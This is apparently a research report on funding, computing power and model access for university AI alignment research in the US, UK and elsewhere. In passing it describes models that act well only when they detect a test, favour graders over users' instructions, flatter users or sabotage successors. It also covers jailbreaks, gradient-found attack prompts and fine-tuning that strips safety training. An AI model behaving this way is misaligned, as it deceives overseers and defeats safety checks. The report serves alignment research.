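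The choice of projects probably reflects who applied as well as the rules. NSF's grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, and most of them came from control theory, formal methods or research on computer-controlled machines, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Control theorists study how to keep a machine such as an aircraft within safe limits, and specialists in formal methods prove that software meets its specification. The organisers invited machine learning and language researchers to broaden the discussion, but the list of participants doesn't include Jacob Steinhardt, David Bau or Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who all run well-known alignment groups at American universities.

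The workshop report argues that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so it is a good subject for public funding. This argument is weaker for some alignment research, which companies have a commercial reason to do because customers want models that follow instructions. Companies have less reason to pay for research on problems that may appear only in much more capable systems, or for results that would count against their own products.

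NSF had made the first awards by December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) described two involving the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. Applications for the second round closed in January 2024. NSF has since archived the programme, and there is no sign of a renewal. Some grants last four years, so a few projects could continue until about 2028.

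A possible successor is AI Forge, a programme planned jointly by NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Granted AI, a company that sells tools for grant applicants, says it is open only to universities and covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Those subjects are much closer to alignment than those of most 2023 awards. Grants would range from about $750,000 to $3 million and last no more than a year, so they would suit hiring engineers or renting GPUs better than taking on doctoral students. The organisers aimed to launch it in summer 2026.

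### More competition for ordinary grants

Alignment professors can also apply to NSF's general computing programmes, where competition has increased. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, NSF's total funding held steady but the number of new grants fell by about 20 percent. The success rate fell from 26 percent to 19 percent, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). That means applicants wrote more than five proposals for every grant, up from about four, and overhead payments don't compensate anyone for the time spent on failed proposals.

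Monmouth University, citing NSF's financial report, gives the underlying numbers as 8,377 new competitive awards from 43,532 proposals.

Allen and Taufer think the number of grants fell while the total held steady because the money is going to fewer, larger projects. A change in when NSF sets money aside could also be part of the explanation. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruptions to federal grants, found such a change in NSF's fellowships for graduate students. Between 2022 and 2024, NSF set aside about $110,000 for each new fellowship at the start and added the rest later. In 2025, it set aside $258,000 at once. The number of new fellowships fell from over 2,000 to 1,500, although NSF committed more money to them than in any of the previous three years.

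Some of the drop in 2025 could be temporary if NSF also paid more of each research grant at the start, since that would leave less to pay in later years and free money for other applicants. Money freed later doesn't help a professor whose proposal failed in 2025 and whose students needed support immediately.

NSF grantmaking did not recover in the first part of fiscal 2026. Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) counted about 8,650 awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985. It found in June that the pace for 2026 looked most like that of 1973, when NSF made only about 1,700 awards. NSF would have needed an unprecedented surge before the end of September to get near its recent totals.

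Median research spending in university computing departments rose 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the Taulbee Survey. Prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 20 percent. In the last of those years, spending at the 90th percentile jumped from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while at the 10th and 25th percentiles it barely changed. Only about six of the 57 departments are above the 90th percentile, so a few very large awards could explain much of the jump.

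Many of the best-known American alignment groups are at rich universities such as Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They are less exposed than most to stagnating funding at less wealthy universities, although a research group in a rich department can still be short of money. New professors have a harder time starting an alignment group elsewhere. NSF used to run a scheme for early-career computing researchers that helped people outside the leading research universities, but its latest call is archived and inactive. Allen and Taufer also describe how well-funded universities win more funding because they can afford staff to help with proposals and can give professors time off teaching to write them.

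### The grants that NSF cancelled

NSF also cancelled many existing grants. The official list it published in May 2025 contained 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Nearly half, 839, were for science and mathematics education. Almost 300 were in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). That leaves roughly 600 for all other fields, including computing.

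It is unclear whether any of the cancelled grants were for AI safety projects. Nearly 200 of them were Harvard's, and the university held one of the two generative AI awards from NSF's safety programme, but this doesn't establish that the safety award was cancelled.

The closest known case to a cancelled alignment grant is a grant for teaching people about AI. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost it more than a year before it was due to end. Miller and Zimmer reported in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that NSF gave her no official reason and that she suspected the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was to blame. An alignment project seems less likely to contain the words that attracted attention, but a professor can't do much to prepare for cuts on this basis.

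NSF also hasn't updated the official list since June 2025, according to Grant Witness (2026), and some disruptions wouldn't appear on it anyway. In April 2026 the government suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, including two that a court had restored after the government cancelled them in 2025. Suspensions don't enter the public grant records, even if they last indefinitely, because they aren't final actions. Berkeley has more alignment research than almost any other American university, but its Center for Human-Compatible AI gets most of its money from philanthropy, which in this case was probably safer than depending on the government.

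### Britain's first safety grants

The British government gave much of the responsibility for funding safety research to its AI Security Institute, which also tests advanced models. The institute's first grant scheme, for what it calls systemic safety, was mostly about protecting society from the effects of AI. It awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 funded projects, 17 of them led by universities. The other three were led by the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI), a healthcare technology company, and the workplace safety regulator's research centre. There were more than 300 applications for the 20 grants, a success rate below 7 percent.

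Few of the projects concerned alignment. The clearest example is an Oxford project led by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, and the project applies this idea to how AI systems make hard choices. A few others studied how AI agents cooperate or compete, which matters for alignment if such agents come to do a lot of work without supervision. Most of the rest covered subjects such as investment advice, disinformation, court decisions and workers' skills.

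The UK AI Security Institute opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in any country. The fund concentrates on security problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. The timetable in the institute's *Grants* allows about ten weeks from first application to decision, which is quick for a government. However, the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. A small nonprofit may struggle to cover a few months of salaries while it waits, though a university can do so easily.

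### The Alignment Project

Britain's largest contribution to university alignment groups is probably the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this sum, worth about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the biggest private donor, though the $12 million reflects a narrow definition of alignment.

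By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, shared among 60 projects in eight countries. The average of £450,000 per project is more than twice the largest systemic safety grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and the institute's staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final decision, which funded about one in 13 of the original applications.

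The fund carries the government's name, but much of its money is private. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies from Canada and Australia. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant doesn't influence which projects are chosen. But one of the fund's expert advisers, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. He is also a leading researcher in the field, and it would be hard to assemble a good panel of alignment experts with no company ties.

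The share that went to universities is uncertain. The institute's announcement describes three of the 60 projects, and university researchers lead two of those three. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how people could control AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. The third project belongs to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit.

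Three projects chosen to show the fund's variety are a poor sample, but the fund could matter to universities without giving them a large share. Half of the money would be £13.5 million, or about $18 million, which is more than the $13.8 million in identifiable grants that Open Philanthropy made to universities for technical safety in 2022, a good year.

The money also went to at least one group that is not strictly part of a university. Maksym Andriushchenko and two colleagues at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won a grant that supports five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). They are studying whether models can detect when they are being tested. This matters for alignment because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

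*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour partway through its training, credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Public and private funders can therefore support the same research, so their combined total doesn't show how many separate projects they paid for.

The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, the Alignment Project had closed applications and considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant schemes. A professor who hired two postdocs with a two-year grant in early 2026 would need new money by early 2028 and couldn't count on the fund to provide it.

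### Two new university laboratories

Britain's biggest recent commitment to AI research at universities has little to do with alignment. In June 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, announced up to £60 million over six years for two laboratories. One, BOLD, is based at Oxford, with University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London as partners. The other, SOFAIR, is based at UCL and also involves Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh.

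UKRI did not guarantee the full amount. It planned to give each laboratory about £8 million at first and to release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026. Each laboratory has £2 million reserved for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. The laboratories will also have access to computing worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government.

SOFAIR aims to build open-source AI with new designs that can run on ordinary hardware. Its leader, David Barber, wants to fix basic faults such as inaccurate answers, which is work on reliability more than on alignment. The project could still help alignment researchers, because an open model that runs on ordinary hardware would make its internals cheaper to study.

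BOLD comes somewhat closer. Its three research areas are new learning algorithms, human-centred AI, and robots and other systems with a physical body. Jakob Foerster, who leads it, hopes to make AI "better aligned with human needs", but in context he seems to mean useful and open as well as safe. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* reports that BOLD's share of the money is £30 million. If a third of that went to human-centred AI, and all of that work counted as alignment, alignment would receive £10 million over six years, or about £1.7 million a year. The real figure is probably much lower, because human-centred AI also includes making tools that are easy to use.

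Public funding for British doctoral training can also help an alignment group without appearing in counts of safety grants. According to the *Overview*, UKRI announced £117 million in 2022 for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of several priority subjects. A student at one of these centres could join an alignment group at very little cost to the professor, but most will presumably work on something else.

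### Canada and Germany

Canada and Germany have also paid for some alignment research at universities, usually alongside other funders. For example, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Its acknowledgements list the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, the German research ministry, a German centre of excellence in machine learning, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Having this many funders protects a project if one of them withdraws, but it also means more applications and reports to write.

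The two governments' largest known commitment to alignment, more than $200 million, went to LawZero rather than to universities. It is over five times the size of the whole Alignment Project. So governments, like Coefficient, have sometimes preferred to give a large sum to a single nonprofit.

### Did public money make up the difference?

The American and British programmes differ more in what they paid for than in how much they spent.

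| Programme | Value | Projects | Mainly about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety programme, first round | $10.9 million | 11 | 2 at most |
| UK systemic safety grants | up to £4 million | 20 | about 1 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | all |
| BOLD and SOFAIR | up to £60 million | 2 laboratories | neither |

In the United States, public money didn't replace what university groups lost from Open Philanthropy, whose identifiable university grants for technical safety work other than benchmarks fell by about $11.6 million between 2022 and 2024. The two generative AI projects in the first round of NSF's safety programme were worth less than a fifth of that, and Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme. NSF then let the programme lapse just as its ordinary grants became harder to win. The main problem was the choice of subject, since the programme's $10 million a year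 could have replaced most of the lost money if NSF's panels had spent all of it on alignment.

The British government supported safety research better than the US government did. One British government fund also gave money to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford for work that the US government could have supported but mostly didn't. The fund's benefit to alignment groups in Britain is less clear because they had to compete with applicants from 41 other countries for its 60 grants.

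Neither country came close to matching the resources of companies or the largest nonprofits. The Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient committed to Resolution alone. Nvidia's promise of $250 million for British safety research is much larger, but it covers only computing. NSF's safety grants and the Alignment Project were also temporary.

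## How much computing power academic alignment research has and needs

A typical university AI researcher can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. At $2 per GPU-hour, four GPUs cost about $1,300 a week to rent. This is enough compute for much of the alignment research on small open-weight models, but far too little for the longest experiments on large ones.

The four-GPU figure comes from *$100K or 100 Days*, for which researchers at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions over three weeks in April 2024. About 60 percent of respondents were doctoral students. The researchers asked what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned. Individual access is the right thing to measure, because a cluster of 300 GPUs doesn't help much if 200 people are waiting for it. Better-equipped respondents could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only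 a tenth of respondents had access to H100s.

About 85 percent had no budget for renting GPUs from cloud companies, partly because renting is expensive. A machine with eight A100s (the generation before the H100) cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price doesn't include electricity or repairs, but buying still makes sense for a university that keeps its machines busy. However, a group that relies on its own machines can't add GPUs for the month before a deadline.

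Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One said the wait for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said it was much longer around deadlines. Forty-one percent used clusters that couldn't spread a single job across several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

The survey had no question about whether respondents worked on alignment. Its fifty respondents were volunteers who heard about it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so they aren't a representative sample, and people frustrated with their hardware may be more likely to reply. Their answers varied a lot. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent mentioned a coming national initiative for all the country's universities, which the Brown researchers found would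 have 10,000 H100s.

A newer and larger survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It covered 229 first authors, most of them academics, and 312 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt for many purposes). Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and around half used no more than four. These numbers changed little between 2022 and 2024. However, the survey measured how many GPUs people used, so someone who wanted 64 but settled for four would be counted as using four.

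Published papers are a worse guide to computing power than surveys. Only about 17 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected reported how many GPUs the work took. Where they could compare a paper with what its author told them, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15 percent had used fewer. Some of the difference came from experiments that were left out of the paper.

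Hardware also takes up people's time. In many groups, graduate students run the cluster themselves, replacing failed machines and updating software, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. If this takes one student a day a week, it uses about $13,000 of the $66,000 that the student costs each year, enough to rent 6,600 GPU-hours. The workshop report also found that the available hardware influences which subjects academics study, partly because students need reliable machines to graduate on time.

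### The gap with companies

Allen and Taufer point out that companies make nearly all notable AI models and that Epoch AI identified none from academia in 2024. They also report that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years.

Academic hardware has improved much more slowly. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware speed rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about the speed of four A100s. Most of the increase came from newer chips, although papers using only one or two GPUs also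 became less common. The figures include papers by company researchers, and they measure hardware speed but not how long the hardware was used, so they aren't directly comparable with training compute. Still, they fit the general pattern of university groups getting more compute while falling further behind.

The count of notable models is a poor measure of how much compute alignment researchers need, because most of these researchers study models that others have trained. Academics publish a lot of this kind of work. Among the foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company.

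### What different experiments cost

Costs range from about a dollar to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The table prices GPU time at $2 an hour and leaves out salaries.

| Experiment | Model | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an agent on 500 hour-long tasks through a paid interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | none of the group's own | $2,000 |
| Fine-tuning once | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 0.5 | $1 |
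| Having AI agents search through 150 fine-tuning methods | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 75 | $1,100 |
| Training from scratch | 1 billion parameters | 768 | $1,500 |
| Training from scratch | 6.9 billion parameters | 6,624 | $13,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 671 billion parameters | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Researchers need no GPUs of their own to prompt a model through a paid interface, since the company runs the model and charges for each use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Tests with short questions cost far less. Much of the research on control is done by prompting, with researchers instructing one model to misbehave and checking whether another catches it, so a shortage of GPUs is probably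 not the main reason the three-conference count found only 9 papers on control.

Prompting becomes expensive when the behaviour is rare. If an agent does something dangerous in one out of 10,000 tasks, a researcher needs to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes an hour and costs $4, the total is $120,000.

To study a model's activations, a researcher has to run the model on their own hardware, and memory is usually the main constraint. Weights normally take two bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a desktop GPU that cost $1,300 in 2024. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, which takes at least two A100s at $19,000 each.

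Many of these studies need little computing time. For example, a researcher can record a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction associated with refusing, which the researcher can strengthen or weaken. Some methods in the Anthropic study combined this kind of editing with fine-tuning within about half an hour on one H200, a slightly newer chip than the H100.

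Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because the GPU also has to hold the gradients and other data for updating the weights. A single fine-tuning run on a small model is very cheap, but almost every project needs more than one. The $1,100 in the table covers about 150 attempts to fix one alignment failure. At most $960 of that pays for five AI agents working for 48 hours, and about $150 pays for GPUs. The full cost would be higher, because the $1,100 doesn't include testing the results or checking the agents for cheating.

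Training from scratch is the only good way to answer some questions about where a model's behaviour comes from. A researcher might compare a model trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text without any stories about rogue AI. The Brown researchers tested whether academics had enough computing power for this kind of experiment. For each combination of model and hardware, they timed a few training steps under different settings to find the fastest, then multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run.

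The results were encouraging for small models. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. The Brown researchers estimated that four A100s could do the same in 18 days with the better settings, or 41 days without them. Four H100s would take 8 days. But the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take four H100s 69 days, and four A100s 170 days. Real runs may take somewhat longer, since the researchers didn't train any of the models to completion.

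A proper comparison also needs several runs, because two models can differ by chance. Three runs with the stories and three without would cost about $9,000 for the smaller Pythia model and $80,000 for the larger one. The larger experiment would take more than a year on four H100s.

Reinforcement learning can cost even more, because the model must generate many attempts at each task before learning from the ones that score well. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a cost of $294,000 for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, excluding the training of the base model. Eight GPUs would need about two years to do the same work. An alignment experiment wouldn't usually need such a long run, but even one a tenth as long, repeated five times to compare methods, would cost $147,000.

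### A grant at OpenAI's rate of use

Companies also use a lot of AI to do the research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's two-year, $412,500 grant to professors at Waterloo and Carleton would cover one researcher's AI use for 172 working days, or about eight months. Three students using AI at the same rate would spend the whole grant in 57 working days, leaving nothing for their stipends.

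List prices are a fair guide to what a professor would pay, but they overstate the cost to OpenAI, which runs its own models. The $2,400 covers only the use of AI agents, not the GPUs OpenAI's researchers use to train and test new models.

The comparison goes out of date quickly. In mid-August, median coding-agent use among OpenAI researchers was just over $600 a day (Fortune, 2026), so the same grant would have lasted roughly 690 working days, longer than its two-year term. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes the trend, and one more doubling would cut the 172 days to 86. Use is also very uneven within the company. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, put the top tenth of researchers above $7,000 a day in August.

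An alignment professor doesn't necessarily need $2,400 of AI a day. OpenAI's researchers have little reason to economise, and most of them don't work on alignment. The search through 150 fine-tuning methods cost less than half of what OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day, and it produced publishable results. But agents make money a better substitute for staff. The $66,000 that pays for a student for a year would buy 16,500 agent-hours at $4 each. I wouldn't want to run an alignment group by replacing students with agents, since somebody has to choose the questions and notice when the agents are wrong, but a group with no budget for agents is now at a real disadvantage.

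### Do papers with more GPUs have more influence?

The evidence that papers using more GPUs get noticeably more citations is fairly weak. They should get more if extra compute made academic research much more influential.

Chen, Bao and colleagues began with 13,921 NLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. In the years up to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported GPU capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, ten times as much GPU capability (40 GPUs instead of 4, for example) went with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. On another measure of citation rank, the difference was about 1.3 points and could easily have been chance.

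The average rank understates the benefit. The same tenfold increase was associated with 61 percent more expected citations, which suggests that compute helps most with the few papers that become very widely cited. If progress in alignment comes mainly from a handful of important results, this figure matters more than the small change in rank.

Hao and colleagues report that papers with more computing power were cited more. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for total processing speed. At ICLR, the only conference in their study that publishes its rejections, accepted papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. They accept that richer universities have better-known researchers and wider networks, which could produce the same pattern. The two studies agree more than their titles and conclusions suggest, since both found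 a positive association and neither can show that extra GPUs caused the extra citations.

Both studies cover only research that people managed to do, which is a bigger problem for estimating how much compute alignment research needs. If a professor gives up on a large experiment and writes a good paper about a small model instead, that paper counts as evidence that small budgets are enough. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper makes advanced AI safer.

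Only 38.5 percent of the papers in the NLP study reported both the type and number of GPUs, and the study's main citation results rest on 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023. The study could not measure how long researchers used the hardware or count computing they bought through a paid API, so a project that spent $50,000 prompting a closed model might appear to have used no GPUs.

### Falling prices

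A professor who can't afford an experiment now may be able to soon. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an experiment that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two.

Some prices have fallen even faster. Getting a model to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, which cut the price of asking 10,000 such questions from $3,000 to $4. This greatly helps academics who want to test how models answer questions.

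The estimated 13-fold annual fall in prices applies to a fixed level of ability. Researchers who want to know whether the newest models deceive their users have to pay for those models, because if they wait a year, companies may already have replaced them. Agents also use far more computing per task than chatbots did. OpenAI's median use rose fourfold between August and autumn, while the estimated fall in prices would have made the same work about a third cheaper in two months.

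The estimate also isn't very informative about experiments on a model's internals. The price of renting a GPU doesn't fall anywhere near 13-fold a year, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up as much memory as it did in 2023. But a new small model can often match an older large one, so a group with four GPUs can study more capable systems each year without buying anything. It is much harder to know whether those systems behave enough like frontier models for the findings to apply to both.

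### What small models can and can't show

The Anthropic study is the best recent evidence that alignment research can be done with little computing power. In it, AI agents tried to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). The models being trained had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, so most university groups could have run the same training on their own hardware.

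For each problem, five agents read the existing research, proposed training methods, tried them, and shared their results. The researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents as a check, and on all ten problems the best-scoring method also improved the model on it. The gains held up when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison was unfair, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because only the agents could keep revising their methods. Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour, so one proposal could cost $1,200, slightly more than the agents' whole search.

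These results suggest that a university group can make progress on a problem for a few thousand dollars if the problem already has good benchmarks and appears in small models. Such problems make up a useful part of alignment research. Many academic groups probably need better access to AI agents more than they need more GPUs.

Several important questions don't fit this description. Some failures may appear only in more capable models, so nobody has a benchmark for them yet. Others may emerge when an agent works alone for days, so each attempt would also take days, making it impossible to try 150 methods in a weekend. The study also didn't test whether its improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now train their best models. A company could easily run that experiment, but it would use up most of a typical academic grant.

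Model size also matters. A test on a model 4.7 times as large is useful, but DeepSeek's R1 is roughly 100 to 300 times the size of the models the agents trained. Small models may also be too weak to plan a deception or recognise a test, so a clean result can mean that they lack the ability rather than the tendency. Researchers sometimes work around this with a scaled-down version of the problem, such as having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They then have to assume that the result also holds when people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

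As a step towards a more realistic test, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That set had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, so a university could have produced it very cheaply. Training and auditing a model like Opus 4.8 more than 50 times was presumably much more expensive, and no university could have bought the early version with a grant, because Anthropic doesn't sell it.

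## Access to frontier models and their internals

AI companies charge for each use of their best models, but they don't sell outsiders the weights, training data or early versions. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without paying its developer, and even a $1 million grant would be poor compensation for that risk. Access to these therefore depends mostly on whether a company trusts a researcher and expects to benefit from the work.

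### What each kind of access allows

| Access | An alignment question it can answer | Usual availability for closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | How often does the model agree with users who are wrong? | Yes, for a fee |
| Reading token probabilities | How close does the model come to answering a harmful request that it refuses? | Sometimes, in part |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Can a few harmful examples undo the model's safety training? | For some models |
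| Reading activations and gradients | Does the model represent a statement as false while telling the user it is true? | No |
| Examining training data | Did a bad behaviour come from examples in the data, or from generalisation? | No |
| Testing intermediate checkpoints | When in training did the model begin to favour high scores over users' instructions? | By invitation |
| Testing unreleased models | Does the model try to sabotage its successor while staff use it inside the company? | By invitation |

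A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 percent of the time. A researcher who sees only the replies would need thousands of attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it comply. With token probabilities, a single query could reveal the one-in-a-thousand chance that the reply starts some other way. However, interfaces may show only the most likely tokens, which may leave out the rare reply the researcher is looking for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's interface, which showed the top five.

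Researchers can fine-tune a model through an interface without holding its weights. They upload examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the researchers query that copy. Such experiments are useful because safeguards can be fragile. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures.

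Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. Someone with only the finished model might notice this preference, but to see it grow they would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves partway through training.

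The kinds of access in the table can't be ranked simply from least to most. A researcher with an open-weight model can read every activation but may know almost nothing about the training data, while an evaluator working at a company may query an unreleased model without seeing its weights.

### The argument that black-box audits aren't enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit, a structured test of whether a particular system is safe or fair, can't be rigorous if the auditor can only send prompts. A model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached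 those answers.

The paper gives the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model has to compare its conversations with conservative and liberal users. Access to the model's activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than another thousand harmless conversations, though it isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

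Gradients help auditors find failures faster. They show which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely, so an auditor can improve an attack step by step. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works whatever the model's design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since they agree that queries are useful.

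The argument is also stronger for audits than for alignment research in general, because an auditor has to examine one particular model, while a researcher who wants to know how deception arises can often study a different one. Three of the paper's authors (David Krueger, David Bau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell) led university alignment groups and stood to gain from wider access. That interest doesn't affect the point about harmless replies, which is a matter of logic.

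### What outside researchers said they needed

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) provides some direct evidence on how limited access constrains university research, based on a review of 66 safety papers published since 2020 and interviews with 12 researchers.

None of the 19 alignment papers relied on a company's paid interface. Eleven studied models that the researchers or their organisations had built, and eight studied open-source models. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which commercial interfaces supported poorly at the time. Evaluation papers used the interfaces much more, because researchers can measure a lot of behaviour just by sending prompts.

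Academics had far less access to internal models than industry researchers did. Only one of the 18 purely academic papers used an internal model, compared with 26 of the 37 industry papers and four of the ten that academics and companies wrote together. Working with a company was therefore probably the best way for a professor to study a closed model in depth. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. It also dates from April 2023, when companies had released far fewer models.

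In the interviews, seven researchers who worked mainly at universities said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. One said a project on how models respond to fine-tuning was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them. Open models didn't solve the problem, because the largest were too expensive and complicated to train.

Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. In one case, a researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the company had trained it with human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that it hadn't. The company could have prevented the mistake with a sentence of documentation.

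Interpretability researchers needed the deepest access, but the lack of it held them back less than one might expect, because their methods were so immature in 2023 that most of the work used tiny models. The lack of access matters more as methods improve and researchers want to use them on large models.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build research interfaces that show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning, offer related models of different sizes, and provide more information about training. Companies would also keep old model versions available so that other researchers could repeat experiments. Most of this access is much less sensitive than sharing model weights, and a company could offer the riskier features only to people it trusts.

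### Why companies refuse

Companies worry that wider access would help people misuse their models, and Bucknall and Trager treat this as one of the main obstacles to access. They point out that even publishing a model's size might give rivals a target, and that people can cheaply imitate a model by training another on its replies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds the risk that an adversary could tamper with a model or turn it into a weapon.

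Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. In 2023, OpenAI gave similar reasons for withholding GPT-4's size and design. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the secrecy comes from each motive, because both justify withholding the same information.

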